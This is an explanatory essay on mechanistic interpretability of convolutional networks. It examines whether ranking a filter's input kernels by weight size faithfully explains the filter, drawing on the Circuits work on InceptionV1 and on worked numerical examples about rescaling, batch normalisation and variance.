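# Whether a Convolutional Filter Can Be Explained by Its Largest Input Weights

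## What a filter computes and what a faithful summary of it would be

A convolutional neural network is a layered program, used mostly for images, in which each layer turns one stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels, into another. The first stack is the picture itself, with one channel each for red, green and blue. Deeper stacks may hold hundreds of channels, and a high number somewhere in one of them can indicate a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel at that place in the picture. Training adjusts the network's weights until it classifies pictures well. Programmers don't choose what each channel responds to, so anyone who wants to know has to find out after training.

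A filter is the part of a layer that produces one output channel. It combines all the channels from the previous layer, which makes it hard to explain, because a sentence with three hundred terms is too long to be useful. Researchers therefore often name only the few input channels that the filter weights most heavily. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describe one filter as a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the same example to ask what justifies leaving out every other connection into that filter, and how much of its behaviour the short version preserves. The question can be stated exactly because a filter only multiplies, adds and applies one simple cut-off.

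### The arithmetic of a filter

Write $A_1, \dots, A_C$ for the $C$ input channels of a filter. The filter holds one small grid of weights for each of them, $w_1, \dots, w_C$, and a single number $b$, the bias. Its output map $Y$ is

$$Z = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c \star A_c + b, \qquad Y = \max(0, Z).$$

Each grid $w_c$ is a kernel, which connects one input channel to one filter. The filter consists of all its kernels plus the bias. A layer with 200 input channels and 100 filters thus has 20,000 kernels and 100 output channels. Hamblin and colleagues note that some authors swap "kernel" and "filter", and *Zoom In* mostly uses "neuron" for the unit that a filter implements. $Z$ is the pre-activation. The cut-off that sets negative values to zero is the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

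The star means sliding the kernel across the channel, multiplying the overlapping numbers at each position, and adding up the products. *Conv2d*, the reference page for this layer in the standard software library PyTorch, gives the same sum and specifies the operation as cross-correlation. *Convolutions for Images*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that "convolutional" is strictly a misnomer. A true convolution would flip the kernel first, but flipping doesn't change how large the weights are, so the difference doesn't affect anything below.

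Here is an invented filter applied at one position. It has three input channels, 2×2 kernels and a bias of −4. A slash separates each grid's upper and lower rows.

| Input channel | Channel values under the kernel | Kernel | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 / 0, 1 | 3, 0 / 0, 0 | 3 |
| B | 3, 2 / 1, 1 | 2, −2 / 2, −2 | 6 − 4 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| C | 2, 3 / 1, 2 | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 |

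The pre-activation is 3 + 2 + 8 − 4 = 9. Since this is positive, the ReLU outputs 9 at this position.

Because the pre-activation is a plain sum, each channel's share of it can be calculated exactly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses this to investigate why a particular image excites a filter, multiplying the previous layer's activations by the weights, entry by entry. This gives each channel's contribution, which depends on the image as well as the kernel. Channel C contributes 8 here but might contribute nothing on another image.

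The ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, so an attempt to reproduce a filter's response can seem more or less successful depending on whether it is compared with the pre-activation or the output. One curve-detecting filter that Cammarata and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 has an average pre-activation of about −200 and gives a positive output in just 11% of cases. Predicting zero everywhere would be right about its output 89% of the time. Anyone who claims to have reproduced the filter's response therefore needs to specify which of the two they mean.

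### Ranking kernels by size

To rank kernels, one has to shrink each grid to a single number, and there are several ways to do it. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) gives a general formula, the $\ell_p$ norm, for the weights of a whole filter. For a single kernel with weights $w_{ij}$ it reads

$$\lVert w \rVert_p = \Big( \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, this is the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing it by the number of weights in the kernel gives the mean absolute weight, which Hamblin and colleagues use as their score for size alone. With $p = 2$, it is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which counts a few large weights more heavily than many middling ones. As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest weight counts.

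These scores can disagree. The three kernels above come out like this:

| Kernel | Mean absolute weight | L2 norm | Largest single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The mean absolute weight ranks the channels B, C, A; the L2 norm ranks them B, A, C; and the largest single weight ranks them A, B, C. These numbers were chosen to produce three different orders, and the scores may well agree more often on real kernels, but a report of "the largest weights" is incomplete unless it names the score. All three scores also discard the sign, so they cannot distinguish a channel that excites the filter from one that inhibits it.

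*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measures the strength of the connection between two channels by summing the absolute weights in the kernel that links them. Where batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel to a standard spread) is applied between the layers, the paper rescales the weights to match. When batch normalisation acts on a filter's own output, this correction multiplies all the filter's kernels by the same factor, so it changes comparisons between filters but not the ranking of kernels within a filter.

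Given a score and a number $k$, the top-k summary of a filter is the set of $k$ input channels whose kernels have the highest scores. It uses no images, activations, or information about later layers. In practice, researchers add a picture or label for each channel, and often note where in the kernel the large weights sit, but these additions need their own support.

### Three claims behind one list

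A person who offers a top-k summary may be claiming any of the following:

1. Ranking: these channels have the largest weights.
2. Reproduction: these channels, without the others, give roughly the filter's response.
3. Interpretation: these channels tell a person what the filter detects.

Only the ranking claim is true by construction. It would hold for a filter with random weights.

The invented filter shows how a summary can fail to reproduce the full filter's output. Its top-2 summary by L2 norm is B and A. Keeping those two and setting C to zero gives a pre-activation of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, whereas the full filter gives 9. This one made-up position proves only that failure is possible. How often it happens in real filters has to be measured. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), who popularised the method, acknowledge in *Visualizing Weights* that they generally look at the largest weights,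 that a long tail of small ones remains, and that they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the tail.

Other writers treat a ranking of weights as if it reproduced what the filter computes, without saying so. *CLIP enrichment circuits*, a student project that traces connections backwards through an image model, assumes that one unit's contribution to another is roughly the magnitude of the weights between them. That would be reasonable if all input channels were about equally active, but this can't be determined from the weights. *EXP-CAM* (2025), a method for drawing circuits in image classifiers, scores each connection by its kernel and the activation energy of its source channel.

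A list could reproduce a filter's response perfectly without explaining it, if no one can say what the listed channels respond to. Cammarata and colleagues distinguish several claims within "this filter detects curves": the curve itself causes the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves (causality); the filter responds to curves of many sizes and colours (generality); and it has no unrelated second function (purity). Causality was a real concern because many of the images that excite their filter most strongly are clocks. Purity seems the hardest to establish from a top-k summary, because the list omits the connections through which a second trigger could enter.

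In two cases from related work, interpretations based on only part of the weights went wrong. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model examined the weights of a small cat-versus-dog classifier. It sampled 10 of 78 hidden units, found class evidence that fell steadily from the top row to the bottom, and took this pattern as support for "heads and ears". Across all 78 units, however, the evidence peaks in the second row. This is an analogy at best, because the model sampled units rather than ranking kernels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a feature inside a language model whose strongest weight connections to tokens, the word pieces that the model reads, were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which the paper calls essentially random. These large token weights didn't help explain the feature, but an extremely strong weight from an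 earlier feature did account for when it fires.

### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks sensible to a person. Kadem and Zheng (2026) stress in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work on language models, that an explanation can have either property without the other. "Windows above wheels" is a very plausible explanation of a car detector, which is a reason to test it in a way that does not depend on plausibility.

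Two such tests recur. The named channels are sufficient if they reproduce the response when the other channels are absent or neutral. They are necessary if the response fails when they themselves are absent or neutral. (Kadem and Zheng write "comprehensiveness" for something close to necessity.) Both come in degrees. For sufficiency one can measure the shortfall over a set of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, much as Hamblin and colleagues do when they state their own problem:

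$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| f(x_i) - f_T(x_i) \big|,$$

where $f$ is the full filter's response and $f_T$ the response with only the channels in the set $T$ left in place. A small $\Delta$ means that $T$ comes close to being sufficient on those images.

In the worked example, keeping only A and B gives 1, and removing only A and B gives 8 − 4 = 4. These add up to 5, which is the full value plus the bias, 9 − 4. When removal means setting to zero, the two pre-activations always add up to the full pre-activation plus the bias, so each test's result determines the other's. After the ReLU, one result no longer always determines the other. If the bias is −10 instead of −4, the full output is 3, but the output is zero both when only A and B are kept and when only they are removed, so the two channels are entirely necessary at that position but not at all sufficient.

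Both tests require intervening on the network. Ablation replaces an activation or a connection with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes it as running the model with a component disabled. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another chosen input. Both methods are causal, because the experimenter changes one thing and observes the effect, although writers sometimes present patching as the causal method and ablation as a cruder one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), on language models, reports that good scores were much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but that the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying on inspection.

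A faithfulness score therefore depends on the kind of intervention used to measure it. The LessWrong post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives an example from a language model. When the experimenters ablated units outside a proposed circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for that name. When they ablated connections instead, the figure was close to 150%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

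The score also depends on the set of inputs used. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two circuits from an image network, one found by testing on sampled inputs and one with a proof that it holds up under perturbation. The provable circuit kept an additional first-layer filter. On a perturbed image, this was the only filter kept in that layer that responded strongly and positively over the noisy region. Someone who tested only on clean images could have dropped it without noticing a difference.

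### What drives a filter and what the filter does

The discussion so far has covered what makes a filter respond. How that response affects the network's final answer is a separate question, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Olah and colleagues call the circuit that builds a feature from earlier ones "feature implementation", and the feature's role in later layers "feature use". A top-k summary concerns only implementation.

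An experiment in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested how filters affect a network's classifications. The network was a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, the experimenters took 100 images that the network classified correctly and set the outputs of eight filters associated with that class to zero. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, while ablating random filters lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The paper describes this as evidence of necessity. It is evidence that the filters are necessary for the classification, but it doesn't show which input channels drive them. The paper's test of sufficiency differs even more from the one defined above, because it amplifies chosen filters and counts how often the predicted class flips.

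The same mathematics can measure a weight's importance to the whole network or to a single filter. Engineers who shrink networks have long scored each weight by how much removing it would change the loss, the measure of the network's overall error. Hamblin and colleagues adapted these scores by replacing the loss with a single filter's response. A kernel can matter a lot to the network's answer but hardly at all to the filter under study. If classification accuracy drops after someone ablates a car detector's "wheel" channel, that doesn't show that the car detector was responding to wheels, since other filters in the same layer also take input from that channel.

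## How a filter is read from its largest weights

The phrase "windows above wheels" comes from the Circuits project, a series of articles, mostly about InceptionV1, that researchers, many of them at OpenAI, published in the journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. Earlier researchers had often displayed the weights of a network's first layer, which connect directly to red, green and blue and so make sense as small pictures. Few people looked at the weights in deeper layers, which connect to channels whose meaning nobody knows in advance. In *Visualizing Weights*, the Circuits researchers write that, as far as they know, their project was the first to map those deeper weights to meaningful algorithms.

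### The procedure

A researcher can draw each of a filter's kernels as a small heat map. There are too many kernels to look at, so the researcher picks the input channels whose weights have a high magnitude. The group's diagrams of the early layers measure this magnitude with the L2 norm. Readers can also open any filter in those diagrams and see its 50 strongest inputs, which helps them check for cherry-picking.

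The heat maps can be interpreted only once each input channel has a label, which is usually a feature visualisation. This is an image generated by a program to excite one channel as strongly as possible. The program starts from an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the channel's response, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Olah and colleagues regard the result as causal evidence, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the response.

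Photographs alone can leave it unclear what a unit detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk, Olah discusses a unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads. It might have been detecting snouts, or some fur texture found only on heads. The feature visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, which fits a head detector better.

The group compares these labels to the variable names a programmer makes up when reverse-engineering a compiled program. A wrong name leads a reader to misread correct code, and a wrong channel label leads to the same kind of mistake. Olah therefore puts understanding the neurons before understanding the weights between them. At the time of the talk, the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers,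 which have 1,056 neurons, the group had good labels for only about a quarter of the rest. A list of the strongest inputs to a later filter could easily include several that nobody could name.

Once the channels have labels, the researcher looks at the position and sign of the weights in each kernel. A positive weight means that activity in the input channel at that position excites the filter, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the filter. Finally, the researcher describes the pattern in words as a small algorithm.

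The signs of the largest weights can be essential to reading a filter. One early InceptionV1 filter detects the absence of colour, and almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour-detecting channels. The group reads it as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). Listing only the inputs that excite this filter would miss what it does. A list of input channels would also omit whatever raises the response, such as a positive bias. Something has to raise it before the negative weights can lower it, because channels that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so negative weights can only reduce the response.

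### The car detector

The car detector is in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of the network. Olah and colleagues report that it uses features from earlier layers to detect wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Under this procedure, one strongly weighted channel is labeled as window-like and has positive weights in the upper part of its kernel, and another is labeled as wheel-like and has positive weights in the lower part.

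The phrase leaves open what a window at the bottom does, or a wheel at the top. That matters more than it might seem. Take an invented car detector whose kernels have just two positions, upper and lower. The window kernel has a weight of 2 in the upper position and the wheel kernel has a weight of 2 in the lower one. The remaining two weights, for windows below and wheels above, could both be 0 or could both be −2. With every part that is present counting as an activation of 1, and no bias, the pre-activations are:

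| Picture | Opposite positions weighted 0 | Opposite positions weighted −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows above, wheels below | 4 | 4 |
| Wheels above, windows below | 0 | −4 |
| Windows and wheels in both places | 4 | 0 |

Suppose two filters both have large positive weights for windows at the top of the kernel and wheels at the bottom. The same two input channels rank highest in both, and most people would describe both as "windows above wheels". But if one filter has zero weights for the reverse arrangement, it responds to a jumble of car parts as strongly as to a car, while a filter with negative weights there responds only to the right layout. A summary therefore needs to include the negative weights in each kernel to predict how the filter responds to unusual pictures.

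*Visualizing Weights* contains a second reading of a car neuron that doesn't use a list of channels. At each position in the filter, the group takes the weights to all the input channels together and generates an image of what they jointly detect. The resulting grid has window features above wheel features. This supports the phrase better than a top-k list would, because nobody had to choose a cutoff. But the grid still shows weights rather than measured responses, and the group warns that it can't capture a position that responds to several very different things.

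### Curve detectors

The group's most thorough reading is of a family of ten filters in an earlier layer, mixed3b. These filters respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. According to Olah and colleagues, the network builds them mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

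Each kernel is a 5×5 grid. When the early curve detector and the later one have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The group interprets this as a search for "tangent curves", in which the filter checks each point along the arc for a short piece of curve running in the right direction. When the early detector has the opposing orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the filter. When the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two agree better.

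Curve detectors that prefer different orientations have the same arrangement of weights, rotated to match. This is good evidence that the reading isn't a coincidence, since a chance pattern in one kernel would be unlikely to recur at the right angle across the whole family. The car detector can't be checked in a comparable way. The shared pattern also makes the explanation much shorter, because someone who understands one curve detector nearly understands the others.

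Longer chains of filters need more simplification. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for dog heads in which one pathway handles heads facing left and another handles heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and the network then combines them into units that respond to both. In a note, they add that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors without going through either pathway. Their account therefore leaves out some connections they knew about, as well as any they never examined.

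### Expanded weights

InceptionV1 does not store the 5×5 grids in the curve example. Many of its filters, including the curve detectors, are in branches with two steps. A 1×1 convolution reduces the input channels to a much smaller number, called a bottleneck, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then takes the bottleneck as input. This reduces the computation the larger convolution needs, but it also means that a curve detector's inputs are mixtures of early detectors rather than the early detectors themselves. Because so much information has to fit into so few channels, these mixtures often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

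The group therefore skips over the bottleneck by multiplying the two sets of weights together. Let $u_{mi}$ be the weight from input channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and let $v_m(p)$ be the filter's weight on bottleneck channel $m$ at position $p$. The expanded weight from input channel $i$ is

$$e_i(p) = \sum_m v_m(p)\, u_{mi}.$$

An expanded weight is the sum, over every route from the input channel to the filter, of the product of the weights along that route. The group computes expanded weights by taking gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) through a version of the network in which the closest linear operation replaces each non-linear one. This way, the group doesn't have to find out how the software stores the weights.

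The same calculation can extend to earlier layers. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a filter that detects black-and-white centres. Its five strongest inputs come from detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, which doesn't immediately explain the preference for the centre. Expanded weights to the layer before those detectors make the preference clearer by showing that the connections together detect an absence of colour in the middle.

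This calculation leaves out the ReLU on the bottleneck channels. A filter's pre-activation is an exact sum only over its direct input channels, which here are the bottleneck channels. Contributions calculated with expanded weights give the same sum (apart from a constant) only while every bottleneck channel that matters is above zero. Once the ReLU has set a bottleneck channel to zero, small changes in that channel's inputs no longer affect the filter through it, but the expanded weights still include their effect. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams leave out one ReLU. A top-k summary of a curve detector therefore makes two approximations, dropping the small weights and treating the path through the bottleneck as linear.

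### When strong influences cancel

Ignoring the non-linearity can make expanded weights less accurate. Worse, it can make them miss a strong influence entirely, as in an example from the group itself.

The example involves high-low frequency detectors and boundary detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, describes the first kind as filters that react to a change from fine detail (high spatial frequency) to smooth areas (low frequency) in a particular direction. Such a change often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine these filters and respond to the change in either direction.

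Here is a stripped-down version. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of one fine-texture channel on the left and on the right. Two directional detectors read them, and a boundary detector adds the results:

$$D_1 = \max(0, L - R), \qquad D_2 = \max(0, R - L), \qquad B = D_1 + D_2.$$

The expanded weight from $L$ to $B$ is $1 \times 1$ through $D_1$ plus $1 \times (-1)$ through $D_2$, which is zero. The weight from $R$ is zero for the same reason.

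| Texture on left, right | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Actual response $B$ | Response predicted by expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The texture channel determines everything this boundary detector does, but a ranking by expanded weights would put it last. A longer list would not help, because the error comes from the multiplication, not from where the list is cut off. The predicted response is zero even when all the expanded weights are included.

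*Visualizing Weights* gives an example from InceptionV1 involving a channel in the layer conv2d2 and a boundary detector two layers later. The channel may strongly influence the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector, but this influence cancels out in the expanded weights between the channel and the boundary detector, because high-frequency texture excites the boundary detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others.

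To detect this, the group suggests looking at the gradient on a particular image, finding the largest gradient that any input can produce, or collecting gradients over many images and sorting them into typical cases. Any of these would reveal the influence in the simplified version, where the gradient from $L$ to $B$ is 1 on the first row of the table and −1 on the second. But they all require running the network on inputs, and reading weights was attractive partly because it avoided that. A simpler precaution is to read one layer at a time where the labels allow it. The weights from $D_1$ and $D_2$ to $B$, for example, are both 1, and neither is misleading.

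### Evidence beyond the weights

The group didn't rest its case for curve detectors on weights alone. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. Four of them treat the filter as a black box and ask what makes it respond:

- Feature visualisations of these filters reliably contain curves.
- The photographs that excite them most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and photographs that excite them moderately tend to contain worse ones.
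- Artificial drawings of curves excite them only near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners don't excite them strongly.
- When someone rotates a photograph that excites one detector, its response gradually fades and the next detector in the family begins to respond.

The drawings are especially useful because the experimenter controls everything in them, so the real trigger can't be some other object, such as a clock face. The group systematically varied the orientation and curvature of its drawings, and the best ones raised a curve detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Plotting a detector's response against orientation gives a tuning curve, which neuroscientists also use for cells in the visual cortex. Each detector's curve has a single bump around its preferred angle, and together the bumps cover the full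 circle except for some gaps, which other filters help to fill.

Ordinary photographs gave a less clear result. One member of the group sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly the filter had responded to them. Strong responses did go with curves, but strong responses are rare. When the group weighted the patches by how much they add to the filter's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of that output. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and it did find subtle curves that the labelling had missed in many of the patches. That seems plausible, but the remaining 45% may also include the effects of connections that the short explanation leaves out.

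This evidence, however strong, comes from tests of the complete filter, including all its small weights. It can establish that the filter detects curves, but not that it does so because of the few connections in the diagram.

Two of the other three arguments concern how the network builds the detectors and how later layers use them. Olah's slides include an experiment on how the network uses a different feature, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the label on that detector but gives little evidence about which of its inputs drive it.

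For the last and most ambitious argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, in a network of around 50,000 parameters. It followed the algorithm that the group had read off InceptionV1: simple edge detectors combine into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curves. The program's author chose the values without looking at the original weights, so the program couldn't copy in details that the explanation had missed.

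The hand-built detectors respond approximately as the originals do to artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations. However, the original detectors respond to curves largely regardless of colour and texture, while the hand-built network is not robust to either. This robustness may depend on connections outside the main account of the circuit. The contributor notes in *Curve Circuits* give this explanation some support, since they mention a study of how shape detectors gradually incorporate texture and "cosmetic" neurons from layer to layer.

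Rebuilding the detectors is an impressive check on the interpretation. A vague or muddled explanation would be very unlikely to yield a working program, and the rebuilt detectors work on the stimuli the group chose to compare. But this tests the algorithm. It doesn't show that the largest weights in InceptionV1 are sufficient for the original response, because two networks can respond similarly to clean drawings for different reasons.

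### The long tail

Olah and colleagues call the early curves and lines "the primary story" of the curve detectors, and mention a long tail of smaller connections to other features. They saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing, but they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They therefore conclude only that if other stimuli excite the detectors, those stimuli are rare or have weaker effects.

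*Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that how much the smaller weights explain is unknown, and this limitation applies to the method in general. The paper stops at the largest weights because examining the rest becomes impractical, and it takes polysemantic neurons (those that respond to several unrelated things) as a sign that the smaller weights could hide something important and subtle. Networks trained to have few connections might remove the difficulty, but the paper considers it speculative to apply conclusions from these to ordinary networks. It also mentions compressing the weights into a few factors and studying those, though the factors can be polysemantic too.

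Suppose a filter has 200 input channels with one weight each. Five of the weights have size 1 and the other 195 have size 0.05. The top five account for 91% of the sum of squared weights but only 34% of the sum of absolute weights. If all the channels are active at a level of 1 and all the weights are positive, the top five contribute 5 and the other 195 contribute 9.75. If the small weights have random signs instead, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.7 in one direction or the other, but the top-5 summary is the same.

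## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

The sums at the end of the last section were calculated as if every channel were equally active. But channels in a trained network can differ in ways that a top-k summary doesn't reflect: one may hardly ever rise above zero, another may stay near the same level on every image, and a third may vary widely.

### A channel has no natural scale

Take any channel $A_c$ and multiply the weights and bias of the filter that produces it by 10. Because $\max(0, 10z) = 10\max(0, z)$, the channel becomes ten times larger at every position on every image. Now divide by 10 every kernel that reads this channel in the next layer. Its contribution there is

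$$\frac{w_c}{10} \star (10 A_c) = w_c \star A_c,$$

so every later pre-activation stays the same, and so does the network's answer. Any positive factor works. Pooling steps between the two layers don't interfere, since the average or maximum of numbers that are ten times larger is itself ten times larger. A sigmoid, which flattens out for large inputs, would interfere.

In the invented filter from the first section, the channels ranked B, C, A by mean absolute weight, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.75. Multiplying channel B's values by ten and dividing its kernel by ten lowers B's score to 0.2, and the order becomes C, A, B. The contributions are still 3 from A, 2 from B and 8 from C. The two versions give the same output on every image, but the top-1 channel is B in the first and C in the second.

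In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024), Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues tested how badly this can mislead a procedure that relies on weight size. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. Between pairs of neighbouring layers, they multiplied each channel by a random factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 and divided the next layer's corresponding weights by the same factor. Then they removed the smallest 80% of the network's weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. The retrained network classified 15.8% of test images correctly. Without the rescaling, the same procedure reached 66.5%, close to the unpruned network's 67.7%.

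The factors were deliberately extreme, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading scales. The good result without rescaling even suggests that the scales produced by training carry some information about which weights a network can do without, although the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they do.

### What batch normalisation changes

Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation between the weighted sum and the ReLU:

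$$A_c = \max\Big(0,\ \gamma_c\,\frac{Z_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_c\Big).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pre-activation $Z_c$ over training images, and the network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$. Multiplying the producing filter's weights by 10 also multiplies $Z_c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ by 10, so the factor cancels. The size of those weights therefore doesn't determine the size of the channel. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out that the weights could in theory shrink to almost nothing without affecting any output.

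Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested the effect on 15 trained networks of three designs. After an artificial rescaling, the networks still chose the same class for 99.9% of images, but the ranking of filters by weight norm was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.14 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When the researchers first folded the batch normalisation into the weights, the ranking did not change.

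That result concerns the filter that produces a channel. A top-k summary ranks the kernels that take the channel as input, and these can still be rescaled without changing the output if $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ change to match. Multiplying both by 10 makes the channel ten times larger, and dividing the kernels by 10 compensates. (Ye and colleagues describe this rescaling for $\gamma_c$ alone, but $\beta_c$ has to change with it for the output to stay exactly the same.) The ranking is therefore as arbitrary as it was without batch normalisation, but the scale is now easy to find. The channel's standard deviation before the ReLU is $|\gamma_c|$, so multiplying each kernel by the $|\gamma_c|$ of its source channel gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the arbitrary factor.

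### Variance and correlation

A filter's response can distinguish between images only if it changes from one to another. One measure of a channel's influence is therefore how much it makes the pre-activation vary. In a 1×1 filter, each kernel is a single number $w_i$, which multiplies the activation $a_i$ at one position, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \operatorname{Cov}(a_i, a_j).$$

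If the channels are independent, the terms with $i \neq j$ vanish and each channel adds $w_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(a_i)$. Safaai and colleagues write the same variance as the squared L2 norm of the weights times the Rayleigh quotient, which depends on how the inputs vary along the direction of the weights. Ranking by norm amounts to assuming that the Rayleigh quotient is about the same for everything ranked.

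Suppose a filter has 256 independent input channels, each with a variance of 1. Three have weights of 1.0 and the other 253 have weights of 0.1. The three large weights would stand out in a plot, and most people would be willing to describe the filter by them. Those three channels add 3 to the variance of the pre-activation, and the other 253 add $253 \times 0.1^2 = 2.53$. The three therefore account for 3/5.53, or 54%, of the variance, and their weighted sum correlates with the full pre-activation at $\sqrt{0.54}$, or about 0.74.

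In that example, every channel varies equally. Now suppose that the largest weight, 1.0, belongs to a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that 20 independent channels with a variance of 1 each have a weight of 0.2. The first channel adds $1.0^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the variance of the weighted sum and the others add $20 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$, so the channel with the largest weight accounts for only about 1.2% of the variance.

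Correlation among the small channels can shrink these shares much further. The 20 small channels form 380 ordered pairs. If all of them correlate at 0.5, each pair adds $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, which raises the small channels' total from 0.8 to 8.4. The first example has 63,756 such pairs, so even a correlation of 0.01 has a large effect.

| Filter | Variance from the largest weights | Variance from the rest | Share of the largest |
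|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights of 1.0 and 253 of 0.1, all independent | 3 | 2.53 | 54% |
| The same, small channels correlated at 0.01 | 3 | 8.91 | 25% |
| 1 weight of 1.0 on a quiet channel and 20 of 0.2, all independent | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| The same, small channels correlated at 0.5 | 0.01 | 8.4 | 0.12% |

All of this assumes that the small weights have the same sign. If their signs are mixed, some of the cross terms are negative and the small channels partly cancel. Large weights can cancel too. Two channels with weights of 1 and −1, a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9 together add only 0.2 to the output variance, the same as 20 independent unit-variance channels with weights of 0.1.

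Channels in real networks overlap. Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining. Where a removal did noticeable damage, they replaced the channel with a reconstruction from eight others in the same layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. The table rows that assume independence are therefore probably less realistic than the others.

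Correlation between channels can also make a short list of them seem to explain more than it does. Suppose the named channels together have a variance of 1, the unnamed ones have a variance of 4, and the two groups correlate at 0.9. The named channels then correlate with the full pre-activation at 0.95, but holding the unnamed channels at their average leaves only 12% of the variance. The named channels predict the response well because they tend to rise and fall with the channels that supply most of it.

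For kernels larger than 1×1, the formula still holds if every position in every kernel counts as a separate input. Neighbouring positions in a channel tend to have similar values, so the arrangement of signs inside a kernel strongly affects the variance it produces. If the four positions under each kernel have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, kernel C of the invented filter, with four weights of 1, produces a variance of 14.8. Kernel B, with two weights of 2 and two of −2, has twice C's norm but produces a variance of only 1.6, because it responds only to differences between positions.

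### The threshold

Variance leaves out a channel's average level, which also matters because the ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. Suppose the 253 small weights in the 256-channel filter are all positive and their channels average 0.5. Together they raise the pre-activation by $253 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 12.65$ on average. Training may have offset this with a bias of, say, −12. If the three large channels also average 0.5, the full pre-activation averages $12.65 + 1.5 - 12 = 2.15$, and the filter often fires.

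Setting the small channels to zero lowers the average to −10.5. The three named channels would then have to add up to more than 12, eight times their usual total, for the filter to give any output. The filter could thus be inactive on almost every image, even though these three channels carry 54% of the variance.

Adding 12.65 to the bias restores the average. Ye and colleagues use this kind of correction in their method for shrinking networks. During training, they push some of the $\gamma_c$ to zero, which makes those channels constant. They then delete each constant channel and fold its contribution into the next layer's bias, or into that layer's batch normalisation if it has one. The smaller network gives exactly the same output as before the deletion, except near the borders of the image, where padding interrupts the constant.

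A constant channel may well have a large kernel. A top-k summary would then list the channel among the filter's main inputs, even though it only shifts the threshold.

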